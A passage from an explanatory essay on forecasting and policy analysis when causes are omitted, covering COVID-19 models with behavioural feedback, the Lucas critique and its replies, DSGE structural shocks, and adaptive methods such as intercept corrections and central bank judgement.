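Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, derives the general result that estimating the effects of k variables from T observations raises the error variance from σ² to about σ²(1 + k/T).

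With 100 observations and both variances equal to 1, including z reduces the average squared error only if the effect γ is larger than 0.1 in size. Including z reduces the error from 1.25 to 1.01 if the effect is 0.5, but increases it from 1.0025 to 1.01 if the effect is 0.05. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, likewise note that replacing a near-zero coefficient with zero can improve forecasts, although the resulting equation is technically wrong.

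If the model already has other variables, ω² is the variance of the part of z that is unrelated to them. In the advertising example, the number of shops has a variance of 1.25, but advertising accounts for 0.25 of this, so only the remaining 1 counts towards the gain.

The forecaster does not know γ, and near the threshold her data will not reliably show whether it is large enough to justify including the variable. The estimate has a standard error of 0.1, so if the true effect is 0.1, she could easily get any figure between −0.1 and 0.3. A wrong decision about one such variable adds little to the forecast error, but the effects of many wrong decisions add up. With 100 observations, including twenty useless variables raises the error variance by about 20 per cent.

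Variables that have always moved together can add more to forecast error. Suppose a firm's print and online advertising rose and fell almost in step, so the gap between them had a variance of only 0.001. The firm's records then contain very little information about their separate effects. This does no harm while the pattern lasts. But if the variance of the gap rises to 0.1, Hendry's formula implies that the forecast error variance will roughly double with 100 observations, even though every true coefficient has stayed the same. Using only total advertising would have avoided this, with little loss of accuracy if the two kinds have similar effects.

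All this assumes no shifts. Hendry and Mizon showed that omitting a cause also biases the forecast if the mean of that cause shifts, which strengthens the case for including it. But breaks can also be a reason not to use causal variables. In an example from Hendry, the exchange rate determines national output up to a certain date and a different variable determines it afterwards. An economist who fits one equation with both variables to the whole period gets biased forecasts, even though the equation includes the correct cause. Using the previous period's output as the forecast is right on average.

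### When the cause must itself be forecast

Now suppose that the forecaster does not know the next value of z and has to forecast it, with an error variance of q. Her mistake about z adds γ²q to the squared error, so including z helps only if

γ²(ω² − q) > σ²/T

With an effect of 0.5 and the same numbers as before, this becomes 0.25 × (1 − q) > 0.01, so q must be below 0.96. The gain is 0.24 if she knows z exactly, 0.115 if q is 0.5, and nothing if q is 0.96. (The calculation keeps the estimation cost at 0.01. That cost is smaller when her forecasts of z stay close to its mean, so the true limit is slightly higher.)

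To meet the limit of 0.96, a forecast of z has to be only slightly more accurate than always forecasting the mean, which gives a q of 1. But forecasters often assume that a variable will stay at its latest value, which can be less accurate than using the mean. If z has a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next, this assumption gives a q of 0.2 one period ahead, 0.94 six periods ahead and 1.04 seven periods ahead. Adding z therefore improves forecasts up to six periods ahead and worsens those further out.

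### People's response to COVID-19 deaths

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually large test of whether to model a missing cause. Most mechanistic epidemic models divide the population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people (SEIR). A transmission rate sets how fast infectious people infect susceptible ones. During the pandemic, this rate depended heavily on behaviour. People stayed at home and governments imposed restrictions when deaths rose, then people went out more and governments eased restrictions when deaths fell. A model with a constant transmission rate omits this response.

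One option is to treat people's response to an epidemic as part of the noise. *Is It Possible to Predict COVID-19?*, a study of Kazakhstan, modeled the transmission rate as a random walk, so it changed by a random amount each period. The study made forecasts for three time frames, and in all three the actual number of cases fell outside the predicted interval. The outcomes were closest to the most optimistic scenario. We would expect this if people became more careful as cases rose, but one country and three time frames are not much evidence.

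Forecasters could also measure behaviour with phone data on people's movements. *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* compared forecasts made 7 to 10 days ahead by identical models with and without such data. For Los Angeles in April 2020, the model forecast 30,716 cases without mobility data and 12,650 with it, while the actual number was 10,496. To forecast further ahead, forecasters would have needed to know how much people were going to move. A Dutch study, *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, found that its model forecast the number of infections accurately only during longer periods without changes in restrictions. Accuracy dropped within a week of a change and recovered the week after.

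A model with a feedback equation does not need outside forecasts of behaviour, because it computes people's response from its own forecasts of deaths. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) tested this approach in two studies.

The researchers first examined 61 models whose forecasts the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had collected during the pandemic. The data contained 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for 57 locations and for 1 to 20 weeks ahead. They measured error as the absolute difference between forecast and actual deaths, divided by the location's population. On average, accuracy fell by 8 per cent for each extra week ahead. Purely statistical models did better than SEIR-type models that were not realigned with the latest data in the first few weeks of a forecast, but worse beyond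 four or five weeks. SEIR-type models that were realigned before each forecast had the best average accuracy at both short and long horizons.

Differences between whole models cannot isolate the value of feedback, so Rahmandad and colleagues then built a simple model of their own, SEIRb, and removed one feature at a time. Its transmission rate is

b·w / (1 + a·f)^c

where b is a baseline rate, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the perceived risk, a delayed measure of deaths per person. They estimated a and c separately for each state. If a·f and c both equal 1, for example, people's response halves transmission. Perceived risk can rise faster than it falls, since people may take precautions more quickly than they abandon them.

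The forecasts started from 46 dates for 53 states and territories and ran up to 20 weeks ahead, which gave 46,116 comparisons with actual deaths for each version of the model. The full model was more accurate than the median forecast of all the models combined, a benchmark that few single models beat. Beyond five weeks, it ranked second against the individual CDC models. Without the feedback, it did significantly worse than the benchmark and worse than most of the individual CDC models. No other feature mattered as much. Realigning the model with recent data helped noticeably, but only up to about eight weeks ahead.

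### Why feedback matters more at long horizons

A small calculation shows why omitting the cause does little harm at first. Suppose that 100 people died this week and that deaths are growing by 30 per cent a week. One forecaster assumes this growth will continue. In reality, people respond to the deaths, so if D people die in one week, the next week's deaths are D multiplied by 1.95/(1 + D/200). This factor is 1.3 when D is 100 and falls to 1 when D reaches 190.

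| Weeks ahead | Forecast with constant growth | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 286 | 179 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 190 |

After one week, the current growth rate already includes any effect the response has had. After four weeks the forecast is 60 per cent too high, and after ten it is more than seven times too high. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* similarly judges that, in real epidemics, holding such influences constant is roughly valid for a week, but not for four weeks or more.

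Treating people's response to deaths as noise would widen the forecaster's interval without moving the forecast towards 190. The response is a systematic omitted influence, linked through deaths to what the model forecasts. It lowers transmission when deaths are high and lets it rise when they are low. If people reacted to deaths from two weeks earlier, deaths would overshoot 190 and then swing around it, much like the waves of the pandemic.

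This also explains why many of the CDC models were less accurate than a very crude forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. Rahmandad and colleagues point out that feedback keeps pulling the number of people each case infects back towards one, the number at which cases stay constant. The crude forecast therefore includes the main consequence of the feedback without modelling it. SEIRb remained more accurate than this forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, but the best models' advantage over it stopped growing at about 12 weeks.

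### Later comparisons

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared a model that used measured behaviour with two in which behaviour responded to deaths. They forecast weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead during the first wave in nine places, including London, New York and Bogotá. The first model used Google's mobility data and assumed that mobility would stay at its last observed level. In the second, reported deaths moved people into a cautious group with a lower risk of infection. In the third, deaths directly reduced the infection rate for everyone.

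They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and outcomes outside them, and divided each score by that of a forecast that repeated the latest figure. The median ratio was 0.64 for the model with a cautious group, 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the model with a direct reduction. The feedback model with a cautious group thus did about as well as the model that used measured behaviour, although the mobility model had the best median in six of the nine places. All three models included behaviour, so the comparison cannot show how much including it improved the forecasts.

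*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without behaviour. In the feedback model, the share of people who keep their distance grows when infections make this more worthwhile. The researchers estimated the strength of these incentives from 120 days of hospital data in each of four American states. The table gives the median root mean squared error of their forecasts, in infected people per 10,000 residents.

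| State | Days ahead | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 60 | 9.8 | 14.8 | −34% |
| Texas | 90 | 12.2 | 24.4 | −50% |
| Arizona | 60 | 5.1 | 11.6 | −56% |
| Arizona | 90 | 15.6 | 26.7 | −42% |
| California | 60 | 3.9 | 7.5 | −47% |
| California | 90 | 11.2 | 16.3 | −31% |
| Colorado | 60 | 2.7 | 2.8 | −5% |
| Colorado | 90 | 4.3 | 4.0 | +6% |

In Colorado, the simpler model's seasonal pattern already produced a winter wave, so adding feedback improved the forecast little. In the other three states, the absolute gain was larger at 90 days than at 60, but the percentage gain grew only in Texas. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of feedback, because the simpler model took its parameters from earlier research, while the feedback model had four additional parameters that Hong and colleagues fitted to each state's data. Some of the improvement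 may come from that fitting rather than from feedback.

### Whether hindsight picked the winners

Researchers who already know what happened can choose a model that would have forecast it. Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb afterwards and concede that it probably benefited from hindsight, but they fitted each forecast only to data from before its date and used the same equations in every state. Comparing SEIRb with and without the feedback is also a fairer test than comparing unrelated models, because both versions share any other advantage of hindsight. However, they chose to include the feedback after seeing several waves. The 46,116 comparisons are also not independent tests, because a model that got the autumn wave of 2020 right by luck could score well in many states at once.

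Unsuccessful models may also have gone unreported. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with behavioural feedback, in which 68 per cent of studies fitted their models to data but only 25 per cent compared forecasts with outcomes.

Forecasts published at the time avoid most of these problems, but they are less clear evidence that including feedback helps. One of the two best long-range models in the CDC collection came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). It simulated restrictions whenever its forecast of deaths passed 8 per million people a day, and it was the only model in the collection in which Rahmandad and colleagues found such a feedback. The other top model, YYG-ParamSearch, did well without any feedback that they could identify. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* examined 12-week global forecasts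 from July 2020. An IHME model had the lowest error, 23.7 per cent, but this was only slightly below the median of 24.6 per cent.

Hindsight is unlikely to account for the whole gain in accuracy from adding feedback, though it may well have exaggerated its size. The strongest reason is that Gozzi and colleagues took both of their feedback mechanisms from a class of models that epidemiologists had developed well before 2020. One of the two mechanisms still matched the mobility data, and SEIRb was much less accurate without feedback.

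A forecast that includes behaviour can still be wrong because of other omitted causes. Rahmandad and colleagues used data only up to March 2021, before mass vaccination and the Delta variant had changed the course of the epidemic, and they warn that SEIRb may need extra equations for both. Bowie and Friston (2024), in *A follow up report validating long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic*, describe a British model that allows for changes in social distancing, vaccine coverage and transmissibility. One round of its predictions still underestimated deaths and hospital admissions by 20 per cent. Bowie and Friston thought this might be because the virus had become more transmissible and less severe.

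## Why policy analysis needs more than forecasting does

The COVID-19 models forecast better once they included people's response to deaths. A minister choosing a new restriction also needs to know whether it would change that response. A forecaster can rely on any relation that continues to hold, but a policymaker needs to know whether the relation will still hold after the policy changes.

### A car on a flat road

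Haavelmo explained the difference with a car. Suppose a driver tests it on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each throttle position. The figures may be very accurate, and he can use them to drive at any speed he chooses. But he learns nothing from them about how the engine works, and they will be wrong as soon as any working part changes. The relation between throttle and speed therefore has little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more, because each describes one part of the mechanism and still holds when other parts change.

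Haavelmo defined autonomy by imagining all the structures an economy might have. The larger the share of these structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. Nobody can measure that share, and Haavelmo called the search for autonomous relations an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge. A relation derived by combining several others depends on all of them, so by this definition it is never more autonomous than any one of them.

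A relation with little autonomy can still hold for years, just as the driver's figures remain useful as long as he stays on the flat road and the engine stays in good order. This is enough for forecasting, but a policymaker proposes to change the conditions under which the relation held, like a driver taking the car up a hill.

Haavelmo's economic example concerns interest rates. Suppose that prices rise when firms invest more than households save, and that a higher interest rate reduces investment and increases saving. Suppose also that for some years the banks raise their rate whenever investment exceeds saving:

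change in prices = k·(investment − saving)

change in interest rate = c·(investment − saving)

Together these give

change in prices = (k/c)·(change in interest rate)

With k = 2 and c = 1, prices rise by 2 whenever the interest rate rises by 1. A forecaster could use this relation successfully as long as the banks kept to their habit. But a government that cut the interest rate to bring prices down would push them up instead. An economist can't foresee this from the equation alone and has to know how the banks behave, because a relation of the same form could be autonomous in a different economy.

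### A slope of 1.5 as a guide to action

The firm that advertises faces the same difficulty. A regression of its sales y on advertising x has a slope of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the link between advertising and the number of shops z that stock the product. The manager decides to raise advertising by 1 in March, regardless of what the firm would normally have spent.

Sales will rise by 1.5 units if shopkeepers widen their range in response to the advertisements, but only by 1 if they widen it because Christmas is approaching, which is also when the firm advertises more. Suppose a unit of advertising costs as much as the firm earns on 1.2 units of sales. The campaign then makes money if shopkeepers respond to the advertisements and loses money otherwise.

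The records of x and y are the same in both cases. Adding the records of z would not show which explanation is right, since advertising and shops move together under both. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts the analysis of this "identification problem" among the major achievements of econometrics. Many causal models fit the same data, and economists can choose between them only by making assumptions or finding new kinds of data. The firm could produce such data by tossing a coin each month to decide how much to advertise. Advertising would then be unrelated to Christmas, and the slope in the new data would be close to 1 or to 1.5, depending on what the shops were responding to.

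The difference also shows in the disturbance. The regression is

y = 1.5x + (v + e), where v = z − 0.5x

In a policy simulation, the manager raises x and holds v + e fixed. This is correct if shops respond to advertising, because each extra unit of advertising then raises z by 0.5 and leaves v unchanged. If shops respond only to Christmas, z does not change, so v falls by 0.5 for each extra unit and sales rise by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. In the old records v was uncorrelated with x and so worked well as a disturbance for forecasting, but in this second case the manager's decision to raise x changes v.

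### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists used large forecasting models to compare economic policies. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these comparisons were worthless even if the models forecast well. His argument has five steps:

1. A forecasting model computes the next state of the economy from its present state, the settings of policy, random shocks and a set of fixed coefficients.
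2. The coefficients reflect decisions by households and firms, such as how much of their income to spend.
3. These decisions depend on what people expect, including what they expect of future policy.
4. If the government starts to follow a different rule and people understand this, their expectations change, and so do the coefficients.
5. An economist who simulates the new rule with coefficients estimated under the old one will therefore get the wrong answer.

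Inflation and unemployment are the best-known case. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5·(inflation − expected inflation)

For years the central bank has let inflation vary unpredictably around 2 per cent, so people expect 2. An economist with no data on expectations will find that

unemployment = 7 − 0.5·inflation

This equation forecasts well, and it seems to offer a bargain. If the central bank raised average inflation to 6 per cent, unemployment would fall to 4. At first it does. But once people expect inflation of 6 per cent, the equation becomes

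unemployment = 9 − 0.5·inflation

and unemployment is back at 6, with inflation 4 points higher than before. Expected inflation resembles the port that stayed open for 60 months. It never varied in the data, so its whole effect was hidden in the constant, and the new policy was the event that moved it.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell whether all prices are rising or only theirs, so they raise output more if past surprises were mostly specific to their own price. If general and seller-specific surprises have had equal variances, sellers treat half of any unexpected rise as real. If erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, they treat only a quarter of it as real, and the response of output to a surprise halves.

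Lucas also estimated how large such mistakes could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had calculated the effect of a tax credit for business investment, assuming that firms regarded the credit as permanent. A temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest before it ends. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent, and found that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would raise the desired capital stock about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

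Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record and expected it to improve. He concluded that economists can predict the effects of a policy rule that the public understands, but not those of a series of unannounced decisions.

### Sims's reply

Christopher Sims accepted the critique's logic but disputed its importance. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), he called it a "cautionary footnote" to the usual methods. Every statistical model becomes unreliable under conditions far outside the data, and a new policy rule is one such condition.

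In his view, genuine changes of rule are rare. Politicians often announce permanent changes, but power passes back and forth between groups with different views, and the public knows this. A long enough record includes periods under each group. The data therefore reflect how people behave when they expect policy to swing, and an economist can use them to estimate the effect of a typical decision.

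The economist also does not need to model expectations separately. Sims compared the problem to forecasting how a tax on peanuts would affect their price. The effect depends on both supply and demand, but if the tax has often changed for unrelated reasons, such as the government's need for money, an economist can estimate the effect without measuring either curve.

He applied the same reasoning to inflation and unemployment, using a 1977 example from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. The policy goes badly wrong only if economists keep believing the first equation as evidence against it accumulates. If they added past inflation, they would soon find that unemployment depends on the gap between current inflation and its recent average. They would then stop recommending higher inflation, even if they knew nothing about the role of expectations.

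This reply is convincing about what economists can learn, but less convincing about when they can learn it. Average inflation had stayed at 2 per cent, so the old data could not be used to estimate the effect of changing it. The economists in the example discover their mistake by observing what happens when it changes. Sims acknowledged that unprecedented policies require strong assumptions, and thought policymakers were right to discount them for that reason. He credited the critique with showing that a policy can be unprecedented in its timing alone. If the money supply has usually gone up or down at random by about 3 per cent a quarter, twelve rises of 3 per cent in a row are as far outside experience as a single jump of 25 per cent.

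Sims still required one causal distinction, between what the policymaker does and how the public reacts. The forecaster of prices and interest rates went wrong by failing to make it. Most models made it by assuming that policy responds to the economy only after a delay, but Sims doubted that the delay would happen to match the interval at which statisticians collect the data.

Sims (2007), in *Monetary Policy Models*, complained that many economists had come to regard monthly policy decisions as trivial or irrelevant and to think that economics could help only with the choice of rules.

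### Whether changed expectations explain forecast failure

The Lucas critique gained much of its influence from the failure of the large models in the 1970s. Hendry (2000) argues in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* that mean shifts explain those failures better than the critique does. Changes in how strongly people react to events need not cause forecast failure.

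He tested this by simulating an economy with two variables, each averaging zero and depending on the previous values of both. Halfway through 120 periods, three of the four coefficients changed sign. For example, a rise of 1 in the second variable lowered the first by 0.2 in the next period before the change, but raised it by 0.2 afterwards. In 1,000 repetitions, standard tests detected the change less than a quarter of the time, even at the most favourable date. But the estimated responses to a shock, which economists use to advise on policy, often had the wrong sign.

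A model may therefore forecast without any sign of failure and still give harmful advice. A model that forecasts badly because of a mean shift may still describe a policy's effects correctly, if the shift has nothing to do with that policy.

Hendry also doubts that expectations change with policy as Lucas assumed. People who cannot foresee mean shifts may do best with a simple rule, such as expecting this year's inflation to equal last year's. If they do, the equation

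unemployment = 6 − 0.5·(inflation − last year's inflation)

keeps the same coefficients when average inflation rises from 2 to 6. Unemployment drops to 4 in the first year and returns to 6 in the second. Hendry cites a 1995 survey by Neil Ericsson and John Irons, which found little evidence of the critique in practice. His own simulation makes that a weak argument, as he recognises, because tests would often miss the changes that Lucas described.

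The two explanations also overlap. In the inflation and unemployment example, the constant rises from 7 to 9 because expectations changed, and anyone forecasting with the old constant would see a mean shift. Hendry's results show which changes disrupt forecasts, and he allows that expectations may have caused some of those changes.

Hendry and Mizon's *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling* proposes a check based on past mean shifts in policy. If the policy variable and its target shifted together so that some combination of them kept the same average, which the paper calls co-breaking, then the relation between them has survived a mean shift in policy. Unemployment plus half of inflation fails the check because it averages 7 under the old policy and 9 under the new one. The check requires at least one past shift in policy.

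### Shocks with names

Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, such as the Bank of England's COMPASS, are largely a response to Lucas. Their builders try to estimate people's preferences and the available technology, which they expect to stay the same when policy changes, and derive people's expectations from the model. Most of what these models leave out enters through "structural shocks". A productivity shock, for example, changes how much firms can produce, and firms then decide how much labour and capital to use.

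The standard example is *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters (2007), which explains seven American series, including output, wages, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, with seven disturbances. These affect productivity, the efficiency of investment, government and other outside spending, monetary policy, the risk premium on assets, price mark-ups and wage mark-ups. Each disturbance follows a fixed statistical pattern over time, and the random draws behind it come from an unchanging normal distribution. To compare policies with the model, an economist must also assume that the same draws would have occurred under a different policy.

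V.V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan argued in *New Keynesian Models* (2009) that a shock is structural only if policy does not affect it and economists can say what it is. They accepted the shocks to productivity, investment and monetary policy as candidates and rejected the other four. Their main example was the wage mark-up, which rises when wages are high relative to the value that workers place on their time. A rise could mean that unions have become more powerful or that people have come to value leisure more, and either change would look the same in the data. A policymaker might try to raise hours of work if the cause is union power, because hours are then inefficiently low, but should leave them alone if people want more leisure.

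Paul Romer was harsher in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016). He described the shocks as imaginary forces and renamed them, calling productivity shocks "phlogiston" after the substance that eighteenth-century chemists invented to explain fire. He objected that economists had given a residual a causal name without separate evidence that the cause existed.

Users of the models reply that nobody can experiment on a whole economy, so economists need an artificial one in which to try out policies. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt made this case in *On DSGE Models* (2018). They also pointed out that economists can judge a model by whether it reproduces the measured effects of particular events, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, even if they doubt some of its shocks. Others treat the shocks' names as provisional. Jonas Fisher argued in 2015 that the risk-premium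 shock could represent changes in demand for safe assets such as government bonds.

This defence is reasonable when the question is how the economy responds to a change in interest rates. It doesn't help a central bank decide how to react to a wage mark-up shock, since the right reaction depends on what the shock is. Fisher's interpretation also raises a difficulty, because a central bank's own actions may affect the demand for safe assets.

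### Testing where a shock enters

Even a shock with a sensible name may be in the wrong equations. Suppose that investment i is the sum of two independent disturbances with equal variances: d, the efficiency of new equipment, and w, the ease of getting credit. Consumption c is

c = 0.3i − d + u

where u is an unrelated random term. Investment raises consumption through people's incomes, but better equipment also leads households to postpone spending. A modeller who assumes that d affects consumption only through investment leaves −d in the disturbance. Half of the variance of investment comes from d, so by the usual bias formula he estimates the effect of investment as 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. In his simulation, a credit subsidy that raises investment by 1 lowers consumption by 0.2. In reality it would raise consumption by 0.3.

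Den Haan and Drechsel (2021), in *Agnostic Structural Disturbances (ASDs)*, devised a test for such mistakes. An agnostic disturbance can enter every equation of the model, with coefficients estimated from the data. An ordinary structural shock is a special case in which theory sets some of these coefficients to zero or links them to each other. Economists can therefore test whether these restrictions fit the data. In the example, they could estimate the direct effect of d on consumption instead of assuming it is zero, provided the model contains other series that help separate d from w.

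Unlike measurement error, an agnostic disturbance has real effects, which spread through the economy over time by the mechanisms in the model. In simulations, Den Haan and Drechsel found that even minor mistakes about the disturbances could give estimated responses the wrong shape or sign. Their procedure could detect and correct such mistakes in samples of typical size.

Den Haan and Drechsel applied the test to the Smets–Wouters model with postwar US data, and it rejected two of the seven disturbances, the risk premium and the efficiency of investment. Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan had also rejected the risk premium but had accepted the investment shock as possibly structural. So an economist can have a clear idea of what a shock is and still be wrong about which decisions it affects.

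The test uses data collected under past policies, so passing it does not show that a disturbance would stay the same under a new policy. Replacing a named shock with an agnostic one may even make that harder to judge, because the economist knows less about what the disturbance contains.

### When a simulation may hold a disturbance fixed

Before holding a disturbance fixed, an economist needs reason to think that the proposed policy will not affect the omitted causes that the disturbance represents. A change in interest rates will usually not affect harvests, for example, but it will affect expected inflation. The disturbance must also enter the right equations, and it must have been unrelated to the past policy changes used to estimate the policy's effect. If a central bank has always raised interest rates when it saw a boom coming, the boom is part of the disturbance, and the economist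 will underestimate how much higher rates slow the economy.

But policy analysis does not need the disturbance's distribution to stay the same, which is a forecaster's main requirement. Suppose the port closes and sales fall by 3, just as the firm is deciding whether to advertise more. Its forecast will be 3 too high with or without the campaign, so the difference between the two forecasts is still correct, as long as the closure does not alter the effect of advertising. Hendry and Mizon therefore recommend separate models for the two tasks. A forecaster can take the baseline from a method that adapts quickly to mean shifts and add the difference between two simulations from a policy model.

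Past changes in policy are the best evidence that a model will correctly predict the effect of a new one. Hendry gives the example of a 1978 model of British consumer spending. Its builders included indicator variables for changes in purchase tax to deal with forecast failures at the time. The same variables later predicted how spending would respond when the government doubled value added tax in 1979.

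## Ways to allow for omitted causes without a full model of them

A forecaster who has no order book can still notice that sales keep exceeding her forecasts and raise the next one, which allows for the omitted cause without her knowing what it is. Engineers, meteorologists and economists have developed several methods like this, ranging from correcting each forecast by the last error to preparing for the worst disturbance that seems possible.

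### Learning from recent errors

In the small model of monthly sales, forecasts from the forecaster's equation, 2 + 0.5·y(t−1), stay too low by an average of 3 after average orders rise from 2 to 5. One remedy is to forecast that sales will be the same as last month. Average sales rise from 4 to 7, 8.5 and 9.25 over the first three months, so this forecast is too low by an average of 3, then 1.5, then 0.75.

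An intercept correction keeps the equation but adds its latest error to the next forecast:

forecast = 2 + 0.5·y(t−1) + [y(t−1) − 2 − 0.5·y(t−2)]

The old constant cancels out, which leaves

forecast = y(t−1) + 0.5·[y(t−1) − y(t−2)]

Differencing the equation, which means rewriting it in terms of monthly changes, would give the same forecast as an intercept correction. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, use this equivalence to explain why intercept corrections often work. The corrected forecast is 3 too low in the first month and right on average from the second month on.

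However, last month's error also contains last month's random surprise, which will not recur. Adding it back doubles the error variance from 2 to 4, so the correction reduces the mean squared error only if the squared bias it removes is greater than 2, a shift of more than about 1.4. Averaging the last four errors adds less noise but adjusts to the shift more slowly.

Forecasters can also let a parameter drift, for example by assuming that the constant moves by a small random step each month. After each forecast, they change their estimate of the constant by a fraction of the error. The Kalman filter calculates this fraction from the variances of the steps and the disturbance. In the sales model, steps with a variance of 0.26 give a fraction of 0.3. The fraction can range from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which is a full intercept correction.

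The table shows how far each forecast is too low, on average, in the months after the shift.

| Forecast | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 5 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Same as last month | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Model plus last error | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model plus average of last four errors | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Model with a drifting constant | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

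None of these methods helps in the first month. They also produce inaccurate forecasts if the error did not come from a lasting shift. If orders jump to 5 in March only, the full correction makes the April forecast 3 too high. If a clerk overstates March sales by 3, the April forecast is 1.5 too high from the unchanged model and 4.5 too high from the corrected one.

A drifting constant suits an omitted cause that changes a little all the time, but it adjusts slowly after a single large jump. Drift seems to be a useful description of American inflation. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change* (2013), Antonello D'Agostino, Luca Gambetti and Domenico Giannone let all the coefficients of a small model drift. Its inflation forecasts were much more accurate than those of the same kind of model with fixed coefficients. The variances of its shocks could also change, so the drifting coefficients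 may not account for all of the improvement.

Clements and Hendry's main example of a shift is the British demand for money in the 1980s. They used a model of M1, which consists mainly of cash and current accounts, fitted to data from 1964 to mid-1985. The model had no variable for the interest rate on M1 itself, which had almost always been zero because current accounts paid no interest until the law changed in 1984. That rate had great potential influence but hardly any factual influence, like the port that never closed.

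Once banks paid interest, people held more money. Over the next four years, real M1 had its fastest rise on record, but the model kept forecasting a fall, and almost all the outcomes were outside the 95 per cent intervals. The same estimated equations in differenced form had no such bias. An intercept correction based on the average of two earlier errors removed part of the bias.

This example favours adaptive methods because it is now known to contain a large and lasting shift. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, report a test without that advantage, in which they forecast the gap between one-year and three-month American interest rates from 118 successive dates, starting at the end of 1969. Always adding the average of the last four errors gave much worse forecasts than never correcting. Leaving the latest errors out of the estimation without carrying them forward did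 better. The series had many isolated outliers before 1982 and no breaks afterwards, so a lasting correction had little to correct.

Hendry and Clements conclude that forecasters should test for a break before correcting. In their exercise, this worked slightly better than always correcting. However, a test can detect a shift only after several errors, so testing first delays the correction and makes it less useful.

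The forecast horizon also affects which method is most accurate. Clements and Hendry cite a comparison between the Norwegian central bank's model and forecasts that simply extended the latest growth rate. Over a single run of twelve quarters, the bank's model was the most accurate and the simple method the least. When the researchers divided the same twelve quarters into three shorter runs, the simple method did best. With shorter runs, it could restart from fresh data after a shift on two more occasions, and the noise in its starting point had less time to build up.

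### Judgement at central banks

Central banks rarely publish their models' forecasts without staff and policymakers first adjusting them by hand. Such an adjustment can work like an intercept correction, but it can also use news that past forecast errors don't reflect. For example, a forecaster who knows that a tax will rise in April can change the April forecast before the tax causes a forecast error.

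Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, found in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that the Bank's official model, COMPASS, had lost much of its role. The model tended to predict that the economy would return to normal too quickly, and staff no longer used it to estimate the effects of interest rates. They still used it mainly to combine the results of other models with human judgements and keep the accounts consistent.

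In one of these judgements, members of the Bank's policy committee changed the forecasts of wages and inflation because they had come to believe that inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied. The adjustment allows for an effect that the models miss or understate, without requiring an equation for it.

Bernanke objected more to the accumulation of judgements than to individual ones. The Bank usually adds each quarter's judgements to earlier ones and builds each forecast by making small changes to the last. He warned that this can "paper over" problems with the models and make staff slower to recognise structural change. In the sales example, a forecaster who adds 3 by hand each month will forecast well and may never ask why sales are higher. If orders then fall back to 2, her forecasts will be 3 too high until she removes the adjustment. Bernanke wanted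 staff to investigate large errors and to review any variable whose forecast consistently depends more on judgement than on the model.

The evidence mildly suggests that judgement improves accuracy. Hendry and Clements cite two studies from around 1990 which found that it did. More recently, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large errors of recent years. But the published forecasts combine judgement with many models and outside data, so the comparison can't isolate what judgement contributed. The Bank's published GDP forecasts were also more accurate than those of COMPASS after the financial crisis, but that comparison has the same limitation. Bernanke suggested rerunning forecasts under alternative assumptions, which would let the Bank separate past errors due to judgements from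 those due to other sources.

Judgement also fails when the people adjusting a model share its assumptions. In COMPASS, long-run inflation expectations are fixed at 2 per cent. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?* argues that the Bank seriously underestimated the inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, probably because it relied too heavily on expectations staying anchored. But it is hard to blame the Bank's procedures alone, because Bernanke found that forecasts had deteriorated to a similar degree at other central banks and among other British forecasters, who all faced the same shocks to energy prices and supply chains.

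### The discrepancy term

An intercept correction is a single number, but a model's error may depend on the conditions. It may be small at low speeds and large at high ones, for example. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to represent this in 2001, for scientists who fit computer simulations to measurements. As *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) sets it out, their equation is

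y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

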